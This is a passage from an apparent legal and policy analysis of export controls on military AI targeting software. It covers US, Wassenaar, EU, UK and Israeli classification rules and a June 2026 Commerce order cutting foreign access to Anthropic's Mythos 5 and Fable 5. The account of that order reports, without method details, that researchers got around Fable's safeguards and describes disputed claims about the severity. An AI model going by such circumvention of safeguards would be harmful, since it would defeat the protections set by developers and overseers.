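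The August 2026 edition of the regulations still prints the full description of 0D521. The date beside it, 6 January 2023, is when the software becomes EAR99 unless Commerce renews or reclassifies it. Commerce last amended the table in January 2022, so the control appears to have lapsed in January 2023. An exporter who reads the description but misses the date could easily think the control still applies.

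### The control on model weights

Commerce took a different approach in January 2025 with what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. A new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers don't publish the weights. The main test was a threshold of 10^26 computational operations used in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two exclusions, for openly available weights and for closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

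Even if it had been in force, the rule would have done little to control sales to allies. Its licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries export closed weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. The threshold was also a poor guide to military use. A model that only recognises vehicles can be useful to an artillery staff, but takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train.

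In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although lawyers often describe the announcement as a repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the deleted provisions.

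The November rule also created a control on remote access to computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It does not cover an ally querying an American language model. As of December 2026, no entry on the Commerce list covers model weights as such.

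### Catch-all rules on military users

Unlisted software can still need a licence because of who will use it. Three sections of the EAR deal with foreign armed forces and intelligence services, and each applies only to named countries.

| Section | What needs a licence | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 744.21 | Exports for military uses or users | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela for selected items; Belarus and Russia for any item under the EAR |
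| 744.22 | Exports of any item under the EAR for military-intelligence uses or users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea |
| 744.6 | Support by US persons for military-intelligence uses or users, even if they export nothing | The same countries as 744.22 |

None of these lists includes a NATO member, Israel, Japan, South Korea or Australia. Even if an exporter knows that an allied brigade will use the platform to choose targets, none of the three sections requires a licence. They would apply if the exporter knew that the ally was buying the platform for Belarusian military intelligence, for example.

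The limits come more from Commerce than from Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) implemented an instruction in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control Americans' activities in connection with "foreign military intelligence services". That phrase doesn't specify any countries. Commerce chose to apply it to the adversaries and embargoed states, and could probably add other countries by regulation.

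In 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a new control on organisations that support foreign militaries, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*. It also proposed to extend the limits on Americans' help to cover military users, military production and intelligence services outside the armed forces. Commerce doesn't appear to have adopted these changes. In the July 2026 table of contents on CustomsMobile, which republishes trade regulations, section 744.22 still has its old title, which refers to "military-intelligence" uses and users. The section that Commerce added in November deals with data centres.

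### The letter of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring it to get an individual licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable system for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a public version with added safeguards. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

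The requirement was very broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident as foreign, along with any organisation incorporated abroad. The same rule therefore applied to a British ministry, a Russian spy agency and Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

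The dispute began with a report that researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the competing accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a handful of minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Nobody has published evidence that settles which account is right.

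Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in the listed countries. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

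The shutdown affected allies as well as adversaries. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back allies' cyber capabilities. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. European governments responded by examining their dependence on American suppliers more closely.

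A second letter, on 26 June, dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so this first easing did not cover allied governments. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on both models, 18 days after imposing it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in return to watch for and address security weaknesses, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. Access began to return on 1 July.

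### How far the existing powers reach

The episode shows that Commerce can cut allies off from an unlisted, general-purpose product in a single evening. Anthropic hadn't misclassified anything, and no entry on the control list had changed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce regularly sends such letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers, and none had covered every foreigner.

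The order's legality is much less clear. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadian lawyers. Commerce could reply that an online model has no fixed destination and that a Chinese or Russian agent can easily open an account in Toronto. That would justify a wide order if Anthropic had no reliable way to screen its users. But Commerce didn't explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

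The power over emerging technology has a different weakness, which is that the act requires Commerce to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies such a technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. They also asked about the evidence, the test for lifting the order, and whether Commerce had measured other companies' models by the same standard.

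It is also unclear what the order controlled. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the dangerous answers a model might produce, and any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly have affected its foreign employees. Dangerous answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. But according to Mayer Brown, the letter named no such item. Controlling all use depends on treating a reply to a foreign user as an export, which many lawyers dispute.

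Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible, but criticises the order for having no standards. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, and Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. The withdrawal left these questions open, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another company at any time.

For targeting software, the most important limit is the grounds on which Commerce can act. Section 744.22(b) covers the risk that an item reaches the wrong country's military intelligence, so it gives Commerce no obvious basis for objecting that an allied army checks its targets too hastily. Commerce would have a much better case if it feared that the ally's copy would leak to Russia.

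Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could handle the models at issue in June in a more orderly way by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing them in the same temporary class that once held 0D521. Every developer would then know the threshold. The history of 0D521 suggests that the hard part is writing a definition that developers can't easily avoid, then moving it to a permanent classification before the temporary one expires.

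### Controlling general models or military uses

Controls on general-purpose models can greatly disrupt civilian work. Legion's Canadian staff lost a tool they used for legal work, and a company with offices in several countries could find that only some members of a team may use a model. Controls on a model that finds security weaknesses also keep it from the people who fix them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings behind the June order and said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

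The benefit of export controls depends on what buyers can get elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that controls cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI. The figures in Woodward and Rogoyski support a weaker version of that claim. In a joint British and American government test of July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Controls can still protect a lead of that size, but they can't completely prevent foreign buyers from getting the ability. An army that only wants a one-page summary of a target has many more substitutes, including the French models that NATO's Maven already supports.

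Controls based on intended military use would burden fewer sales. A bank in Warsaw could buy a data-fusion platform without a licence, while an army buying it for target nomination would need one. The EAR already has rules of this kind for Russia, China and a few other countries. Commerce could write a similar rule for target nomination by any foreign army, with quick approval for close allies.

A rule based on intended use would work badly against hackers, because someone planning an attack can pose as a security tester. This is the best argument for controlling a model with strong cyber capabilities by what it can do. In arms sales to allies, however, the seller knows the buyer, the contract describes the work, and the seller's engineers often meet the people who will use the software. Intended use is therefore a better trigger than model size for these sales.

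A use-based rule would still have a serious gap after the sale. An army might buy access to a language model for supply reports and start using it for target summaries a year later. The rule depends on the exporter's "knowledge", so it would not apply to the new use until the provider learned of the change. Requiring licences would also slow purchases that governments now want to make quickly, and the delay would be hard to justify if officials approved nearly every application.

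### Classifying the platform and the language model

The data-fusion platform is part 1 of the hypothetical sale. The early marketing plans that help keep its basic version off the munitions list also help keep it out of the 600 series, because Commerce's "specially designed" test has exceptions similar to State's. A connector written for this army might still fall under Commerce's entry 3D611 even if State's rules don't cover it.

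The basic platform still isn't automatically EAR99. It almost certainly encrypts data, and under the Commerce list exporters must check information-security functions against Category 5, Part 2, even when they are just one feature of a product. If an encryption entry applies, the sale may still be possible, because licence exceptions cover much of this trade with allies, but the company may have to file paperwork first. If no entry applies, the platform is EAR99 and can probably go to the NATO buyer without a licence. Sections 744.21 and 744.22 don't change this, because the buyer's country isn't on either section's list.

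Part 4, the commercial language model, probably also needs no licence for this buyer, subject to the same encryption check. ECCN 4E091 no longer exists, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and nothing about a general writing tool suggests a 600-series entry. A version that the provider tunes on the army's old target reports should be reviewed separately, because the company could no longer easily show that it developed that version for general use.

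A letter like the one of June 2026 could change the answer for either product overnight. The language model is more exposed because it runs on its provider's servers, and a provider that couldn't separate its users by nationality might have to cut off access for everyone. If that happened in the hypothetical sale, the platform would still propose rocket launchers as targets, but the officers would lose the one-page summaries they relied on. The company can reduce that risk by building the platform to work with more than one language model and testing the substitute before delivery.

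## Classifying the software under international, European and Israeli rules

A French, British or Israeli company could offer the NATO army much the same $90 million package, but it would check the five parts against different lists. Even in the American sale, if the buyer retrains the vehicle-recognition model and sends the new weights to a neighbouring army, it becomes an exporter under its own country's law and may also need American consent.

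### How the Wassenaar lists work

Most of these national lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary arrangement that dates from 1996. Each government writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides on licences itself, and no member can force another to refuse a sale. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, members also exchange information every six months about arms deliveries to non-members in eight categories, which include battle tanks, warships and missiles but not software.

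Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its control lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a new entry. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and every EU state except Cyprus. Israel is not a member. In 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, cameras and parachutes, among others, and removed some temperature sensors that they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair mentions no change concerning AI. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

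### The military entries closest to targeting software

Entry ML5 of the Wassenaar munitions list covers fire control, surveillance and warning equipment. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which follows the Wassenaar numbering, includes weapon control systems, target acquisition systems, recognition or identification equipment, and data fusion equipment under ML5. All of them must be specially designed for military use. These descriptions are closer to AI targeting products than the US entries are, because the US list mentions target recognition only as a feature of particular sensors. But ML5 covers equipment and systems, so a program sold as a download doesn't obviously fit.

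ML11 in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers military electronics that no other entry names. It includes equipment for monitoring the electromagnetic spectrum for military intelligence, which fits the signals module if the company sells it with receivers. It also includes "Automated Command and Control Systems". Their main functions, as defined, include collecting information, displaying the situation, calculating how to allocate forces and preparing data for decisions. These functions fairly describe decision support, although the definition describes systems that include specialised hardware.

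ML21 covers software, and three of its paragraphs matter here:

- ML21.a covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment. A connector that operates a howitzer's fire control computer could qualify.
- ML21.b.4 covers software that is specially designed for military use and also specially designed for command, communications, control and intelligence.
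- ML21.c covers software specially designed or modified so that unlisted equipment can perform the military functions of listed equipment.

The second of these paragraphs is the closest to an entry for stand-alone targeting software, and it applies whether or not the software uses AI. The EU's 2009 *List of Defence-Related Products* already included a version of this paragraph, which required only that the software be specially designed for command and intelligence applications.

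The argument that a program on ordinary office servers isn't military electronics is weaker under ML21.c than under US dual-use rules, where it is promising. If a fusion program lets those servers do the work of listed data fusion equipment, running on ordinary hardware doesn't exempt it.

ML22 covers technology "required" to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed items. Technology includes technical assistance such as training and consulting, so the six engineers can export it by explaining something in a meeting. The entry excludes the minimum technology a customer needs to install, operate, check or repair an item whose export the government has approved. That exception would probably cover showing the army's staff how to run an approved model, but probably not teaching them to develop a better one.

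### Applying the tests to data and models

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines "required" technology as only the portion that is peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled performance or function. It doesn't define "specially designed". Under its general notes, a term has a special meaning only when it appears in quotation marks, and "specially designed" never does, so the dictionary meaning applies. The US regulations define the term using a two-part test with five exceptions.

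This gap helps to explain why, as SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann found, governments apply the test differently. One licensing office might ask whether a bank could use the fusion platform as it stands, while another might look only at the features the company wrote for this army. Both readings of the phrase would be sensible, but they could lead to opposite answers about the same code.

For AI, Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development:

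1. Basic learning algorithms usually fail the "required" test, because they have so many other applications. This holds even if the finished model is on a list.
2. Training data becomes more revealing as developers select, label, reduce and augment it for a goal.
3. For the trained model, the exporter asks how far those choices help a listed item reach a controlled characteristic or function.

The vehicle-recognition model's neural network design is probably in textbooks, so it can be exported freely. Labelled pictures of rocket launchers strongly suggest military recognition equipment, and weights trained on them have the same purpose.

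The exporter still has to link the model to a listed item, because ML22 controls technology only in relation to one. If the model runs inside a military camera, the camera is the obvious item. If it runs on an office server, the exporter first has to decide whether the server and its software together count as a listed system.

It is also unclear whether the weights are software or technology. The UK government defines a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. A file of weights on its own contains only numbers, so it fits better under technology, which under the UK military list can take the form of models, formulae or algorithms. If the company packages the weights with the code that runs them, it is exporting software as well. The classification matters because technology has to meet the "required" test, while most software entries use "specially designed".

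Brockmann also suggests asking whether a model would let a system perform tasks with a high potential for misuse, such as violating the law of war. That is a sensible question for the official who decides on the licence, but it can't determine whether the model is on the list, because misuse isn't part of either legal test. The method is also least useful for models trained on huge unlabelled datasets, as most large language models are, because the data has no labels that could reveal a military purpose.

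### Open-weight models

The public-domain exemption covers technology and software made available without restrictions on further sharing. Copyright doesn't count as such a restriction. A model whose weights anyone may download and share can therefore usually go to an allied army without a licence, even if the army wants to use it to summarise targets.

The public-domain exemption varies by jurisdiction. ML22 explicitly excludes public-domain technology, but ML21 has no such exclusion for software. Governments put the software exemption in a separate general note. An older EU text on EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU legislation, applies the exemption only to the dual-use categories, while Australia's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* applies it to all software controls, including the military ones. A freely published program for military command might therefore be exempt in Australia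 but remain on the military list in an EU country. General-purpose models rarely raise this problem because their developers didn't specially design them for military use.

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as military use. This may not take the model out of the public domain, because the Wassenaar definition covers restrictions on passing the model on. A licence that limits who may receive a copy probably does take it out.

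The exemption also applies only to the published version. If a company tunes an open model on an army's old target reports and keeps the result private, the new weights are not in the public domain, and the company has to classify them again. A company also cannot easily escape control by publishing a model that is already on a control list, because uploading it where foreigners can download it is normally a transfer that needs permission first.

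### The European Union

The EU has one set of rules for dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. Military exports are left to the member governments. They agree on a Common Military List, which closely follows Wassenaar, but each government decides on licence applications from its own companies. Most dual-use items can move between EU countries without a licence, while military items normally need a transfer licence under a 2009 directive that simplifies the procedure.

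EU governments last updated the Common Military List on 23 February 2026. The list attached to Directive 2009/43/EC must match it exactly, so the European Commission adopted the new text in July in its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 10.7.2026 amending Directive 2009/43/EC* (2026). Governments have about three months from publication to change national law. The dual-use list changed in November 2025, when the Official Journal published the Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025). It usually changes once a year, according to *Check your material master*, a guide by the trade-software company AEB.

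A member state can also control items that the EU list doesn't name, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes these national lists together, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the July 2026 edition. Other member states may then require licences for items on these lists. If one country wrote a workable entry for target-nomination software, others could use it without waiting for all 27 to agree.

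The regulation's general catch-all, Article 4, is much like the international one, so it doesn't affect an ordinary sale to a NATO army. Whether Article 4 applies normally depends on what the authorities have told the exporter or what the exporter knows. Some governments go further. Latvia, for example, requires a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion, according to the European Commission (2026).

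Article 5 has a different catch-all, for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. These are dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities say the items may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the law of war. An exporter who discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

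Unlike the American catch-alls, this catch-all has no list of countries, so it could apply to a NATO member outside the EU, such as Canada or Türkiye. It also refers to violations of the law of war, the main danger of careless targeting. Its weakness is its definition of the product, which depends on covert surveillance. A program that ranks people as suspected fighters from their phone records comes much closer to that definition than one that finds launchers in drone pictures, although an army could misuse either. A program specially designed for military intelligence may belong on the military list, where national rules apply instead.

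### The United Kingdom

The British military list has a broader software entry than Wassenaar's. It reproduces the three paragraphs described above and adds ML21.d, which covers "other" software specially designed or modified for military use. The 2022 Wassenaar text has no such paragraph.

The word "modified" in ML21.d matters a great deal to a company that started with civilian customers. The company can argue that its fusion platform falls outside ML21.b.4 because banks were among the intended users from the beginning. That history doesn't help much under ML21.d once engineers have adapted the product for an army. The unmodified commercial version should stay off the military list, because a customer's military use isn't enough to put it there.

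British law also treats source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as technology under ML22. A company that delivers a finished program and later lets the army inspect its source code may therefore need to classify two separate exports.

The United Kingdom amended its control lists in 2025, but *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* describes the changes to ML21 and several other military entries as editorial amendments and changes to definitions. For dual-use items, England, Scotland and Wales use a version of the EU's 2009 regulation, while the current EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland. Companies in Northern Ireland therefore have to consider the EU's cyber-surveillance catch-all, which the 2009 regulation lacks.

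### Israel

Israel regulates these sales through its Defense Export Control Law of 2007, which followed American protests over Israeli arms deals with China. The Defense Export Controls Agency, part of the defence ministry, issues the licences and approved exports of the Pegasus spyware. Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but bases its control lists on Wassenaar's.

The law covers defence equipment, defence know-how and defence services. Know-how includes information needed to develop, produce or use the equipment, much as in ML22, but also knowledge about how armed forces organise, train and fight. A former Israeli officer who teaches an ally's staff to run a targeting cell might therefore need a licence even if they hand over no software or technical documents.

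An Israeli company normally needs one licence to market a defence product abroad and another to export it, so it has to classify the product before the first sales pitch. This gives officials an early chance to object, but it works poorly for software because the company may not yet know which weapons the buyer wants to connect or whose data will retrain the model. The software it exports may therefore differ a good deal from what it described.

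The customer also determines which ministry is responsible. The defence ministry handles listed dual-use items for military customers, and the economy ministry handles those for civilian customers. If the fusion platform contains listed encryption, the economy ministry would handle a sale to a foreign bank, and the defence ministry would handle a sale to a foreign army.

### The same package from three sellers

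The table assumes that a company in each place developed the product itself and that the defence ministry of the company's home country paid for the early work on the recognition model. The buyer is a NATO army outside the seller's country.

| Part | EU member state | United Kingdom | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-fusion platform | Basic version off the military list; a version for the army may meet ML21.b.4 or ML21.c | Basic version off the military list; a version adapted for the army probably meets ML21.d | Similar to the EU, but classified before marketing |
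| Vehicle-recognition model | Probably ML21 or ML22, if the data shows a military purpose | Probably ML21.d | Probably defence equipment or know-how |
| Signals module | Military list | Military list | Defence equipment |
| Commercial language model | Off the military list | Off the military list, unless adapted for the army | Off the military list |
| Six engineers | ML22, for controlled technology they pass on | ML22, for controlled technology they pass on | Defence know-how or services |

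The signals module is classified the same way under every export control system, including that of the United States, because governments have long treated military signals intelligence as sensitive. The systems differ most on the platform. An EU government that reads "specially designed" narrowly could leave even the army's version off its military list, while a British exporter would struggle to reach that result.

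Whether the language model counts as "modified" may depend on how it is adapted. Tuning it on the army's target reports changes its weights for a military purpose, so ML21.d could apply in the UK if the tuned model counts as software. Adding a page of written instructions to each request leaves the weights unchanged, and it would be hard to call the result a modified program.

### Whether the Arms Trade Treaty covers software

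The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess the risk of certain exports before approving them, but it covers less than the military lists do. Article 2 covers eight categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 adds the ammunition that these weapons fire, launch or deliver. Article 4 adds parts and components, if the export is in a form that "provides the capability to assemble" the weapons.

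On a narrow reading, the treaty does not cover targeting software. Software isn't one of the eight categories, it isn't fired like ammunition, and a headquarters program can't be used to assemble a tank. The drafters did not add an article on software and technology, although the Wassenaar Arrangement had controlled both for years.

The broad reading relies on Article 4. A modern missile launcher can't work without its fire control software, and the treaty doesn't require components to be physical objects. If a company ships a launcher's parts and sends the software separately, excluding the software from the article would undermine it. Supporters of this reading can also point to Article 5, which encourages governments to apply the treaty to the broadest range of conventional arms.

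The broad reading is persuasive for software that goes inside a weapon as part of a set. It is harder to apply to a fusion platform that suggests targets to an officer, because the buyer's launchers would all be complete without it. Article 5's encouragement is also not binding. For the invented package, the narrow reading is stronger, except perhaps for a connector that forms part of a weapon's own fire control.

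Whether the treaty covers the software makes less difference in Europe, because the EU states and the United Kingdom assess the risks of exporting anything on their military lists. The United States and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so it doesn't bind them as parties. The treaty's wording matters most for a party that controls only what the treaty requires, because that government could approve the export of a targeting program without assessing it under the treaty.

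### The prospects for clearer rules

Brockmann proposes adding entries for sensitive AI technologies to the Wassenaar or EU control lists, with technical parameters that would make data and models easier to classify. His example is facial recognition, which SIPRI (2025) also used as the test case in a policy paper on civilian technology in military and security equipment. Target nomination would be harder to define than facial recognition because it combines many ordinary tasks, such as searching, sorting and drawing maps, rather than performing one recognisable task. A developer can also easily escape a detailed definition by dropping one step, as the expired American control on image-analysis software shows.

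The other difficulty is getting the Wassenaar members to agree. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine for problems in reaching decisions in the export control groups. The Wassenaar members still revised entries on cameras and lasers in 2025, so Russia doesn't block everything. But they probably won't agree on a definition of targeting software soon, because both sides are using it in the war.

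EU governments have already worked around this. By May 2025 all of them had accepted commitments to control additional items, and the Commission then added those items to the EU control list, with effect from November. The EU could add an AI entry the same way. That entry would bind European companies but not American or Israeli ones, so a buyer could order from the country with the weaker rule.

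Brockmann also wants governments to say which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. Those changes could stop some dangerous exports, but neither would cover most sales of decision-support software to allies.

His proposal for published guidance on "specially designed" and "required" is much easier to carry out, because it needs neither a new control-list entry nor Russia's vote. One government could publish a dozen worked examples, including a vehicle detector trained partly on commercial pictures and a language model tuned on military reports. Governments might publish conflicting answers at first, but exporters already face those conflicts and often discover them only after applying for a licence.

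## Choosing the sales route and assessing the buyer

Once the American company has classified the $90 million package, it and the NATO army have to settle who the seller will be. The army could buy all five parts from the company, or it could ask the US government to sell it the package. The signals module needs the State Department's approval, while the basic data-fusion platform and the commercial language model probably need no licence.

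### Four ways to make the sale

In a Foreign Military Sale, the US government is the seller. The State Department decides whether to approve the sale, the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) oversees it, and one of the armed services normally buys the goods from the contractor. The buyer signs a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. Its standard terms restrict how the buyer may use the goods, require American consent before the buyer passes them on, and let American officials inspect them.

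In a direct commercial sale, the buyer signs a contract with the company. The company applies to the State Department for a licence, or for approval of a technical assistance agreement if its engineers will provide defence services. The department usually consults the Pentagon. For classified items and "significant military equipment", the more sensitive part of the munitions list, the buyer also signs form DSP-83, a promise not to transfer the items without American permission.

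Buyers can't always choose between these two routes, because the US government sells some items only through its own channel. Executive Order 14268, the White House's *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* (2025), told the State Department and the Pentagon to limit the list of these items to the most sensitive technology and to write clear criteria for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee objected in *HFAC-Led Foreign Military Sales Reforms Pass in the NDAA* (2025) that the list kept some items in a slow government channel when faster commercial ones existed. In December 2025 the House passed the annual defence bill, which included a requirement to review the list regularly.

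A licence exemption lets a company export listed items without applying for a licence if the sale meets published conditions. The company decides for itself whether the sale qualifies. If the export is large enough to require congressional notification, the company normally has to notify the State Department in writing and enclose the signed contract and a DSP-83, under a regulation reprinted in FindLaw's *Congressional certification pursuant to Section 36(c) of the Arms Export Control Act* (2025).

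If the item needs no licence at all, the parties sign an ordinary contract and no official reviews it.

| Route | Who reviews the sale | What the buyer signs | What Congress sees | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-to-government sale | State and the Pentagon | Letter of Offer and Acceptance | Notice of sales above the thresholds | A web notice, then a fuller text in the Federal Register |
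| Licensed commercial sale | State, usually with the Pentagon | Contract, plus a DSP-83 for sensitive items | Notice of sales above the thresholds | Notices to Congress, in batches in the Federal Register |
| Licence exemption | The exporter | Contract, and for some large sales a DSP-83 | Normally nothing below the thresholds | Normally nothing |
| No licence needed | The exporter | Contract | Normally nothing | Normally nothing |

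The public learns about government sales sooner than about commercial ones. The State Department has posted new notices of government sales on its website since 26 February 2026, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Major Arms Sales* page. Commercial notices can take longer. In February 2026, the department published 49 letters to Congress about commercial licences in a single batch.

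Associated Press' *US approves $23 billion in arms sales to Arab allies* (2026) reports that $6 billion of the sales approved that March needed no notification. A State Department official said these were either changes to earlier packages or purely commercial sales, and that the details were not public.

### What Congress can do with a notice

Congress usually hears of a large sale twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes an informal notice to the two foreign affairs committees, 20 to 40 days before the formal one. Members can then raise concerns in private. If one places a "hold" on the sale, State generally doesn't send the formal notice, though it is free to do so.

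The formal notice starts a waiting period during which Congress can pass a joint resolution to block the sale. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against sales connected with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override them.

Senators have less time to act on a commercial sale to a NATO member than on a government-to-government sale. For a government-to-government sale, they can try to force a resolution out of committee after five days. The law doesn't allow this for commercial sales, where the committee gets ten days of the 15-day waiting period.

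Congress can also pass an ordinary law to block a sale at any time before delivery. That gives it years to reconsider the sale of a frigate but could leave it almost no time for software, which a company can deliver within minutes of receiving its licence.

### The thresholds and the $90 million package

The formal notice depends mainly on the price and the buyer. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service gives these thresholds for both government and commercial sales:

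| Buyer | Waiting period | Major defence equipment | Defence articles or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million |
| Everyone else | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million |

Major defence equipment is significant military equipment that cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce in total. Separate thresholds apply to construction and firearms. A sale to an ally in the first row loses its special terms if it also involves a country outside the group.

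The thresholds in the first row date from 2002 and those in the second from 1981. A House bill would raise the $14 million threshold to $30 million and the $25 million threshold to $105 million (Shetty, 2025, *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*). The administration had asked for thresholds of $55 million or more for NATO allies.

The *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* doesn't seem to have become law. The latest step listed on its page at the legislative tracker wtfvote.us (2025) is a committee vote of 27 to 23. According to the Congressional Record, State notified Congress of an $80.1 million Army sale to Greece in July 2026, which would be surprising if the notification threshold had already risen to $105 million.

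To apply these rules to the invented package, suppose the company charges $40 million for the platform, $20 million for the signals module, $15 million for the engineers, $12 million for the recognition model and $3 million for the language model.

For the NATO army, the total is below $100 million on every route, so Congress would get a formal notice only if at least $25 million of the package counted as major defence equipment. The signals module alone wouldn't reach that figure, but together with the recognition model it would cost $32 million.

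For a buyer such as Kuwait, the sales route can affect whether Congress must receive notice. A government sale of the whole package would exceed $50 million and need 30 days' notice to Congress. In a commercial sale, the company might export the platform and the language model separately under Commerce's rules. The parts that need State's approval would then total $47 million, just under the threshold. Congress would still get a notice if the $20 million signals module counted as major defence equipment.

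Price is a crude measure of what software can do, because an extra copy of a trained model costs almost nothing to make and a company can sell a powerful model cheaply to win a customer.

If an item's technology or capability rises before delivery above the level in the original notice to Congress, the administration must send Congress a report at least 45 days before delivering it. This requirement lasts ten years and also covers commercial sales. It could apply to a retrained model, although "before delivery" is hard to define when a new version arrives every month. Congress would probably never have received a notice of the $90 million sale to the NATO army, so the requirement would not apply to that sale.

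### Two air-defence sales and NATO's Maven

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) shows how much Washington can disclose about command software. IBCS, made by Northrop Grumman, connects radars and missile launchers from different systems into one air-defence network. The recent notices about it don't mention AI, but like targeting software, it merges data from many sensors to help operators decide what to shoot.

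Denmark's purchase went through the ordinary process. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Denmark* (2025) notice, dated 5 December, estimates the cost at $3.0 billion. The package includes eight launchers, two radars, two operations centres and six network relays. Between 21 and 31 American officials and contractors would travel to Denmark for up to seven years to install and support the equipment and train its users.

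The administration notified Congress of the Kuwait sale, with an estimated price of $2.5 billion, on 1 May 2026, and this time it skipped the waiting period. The Congressional Record (2026) includes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's finding that an emergency required immediate sales to several countries, and it lists IBCS under Kuwait. According to Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026), the State Department did not answer questions about why it issued the emergency notices.

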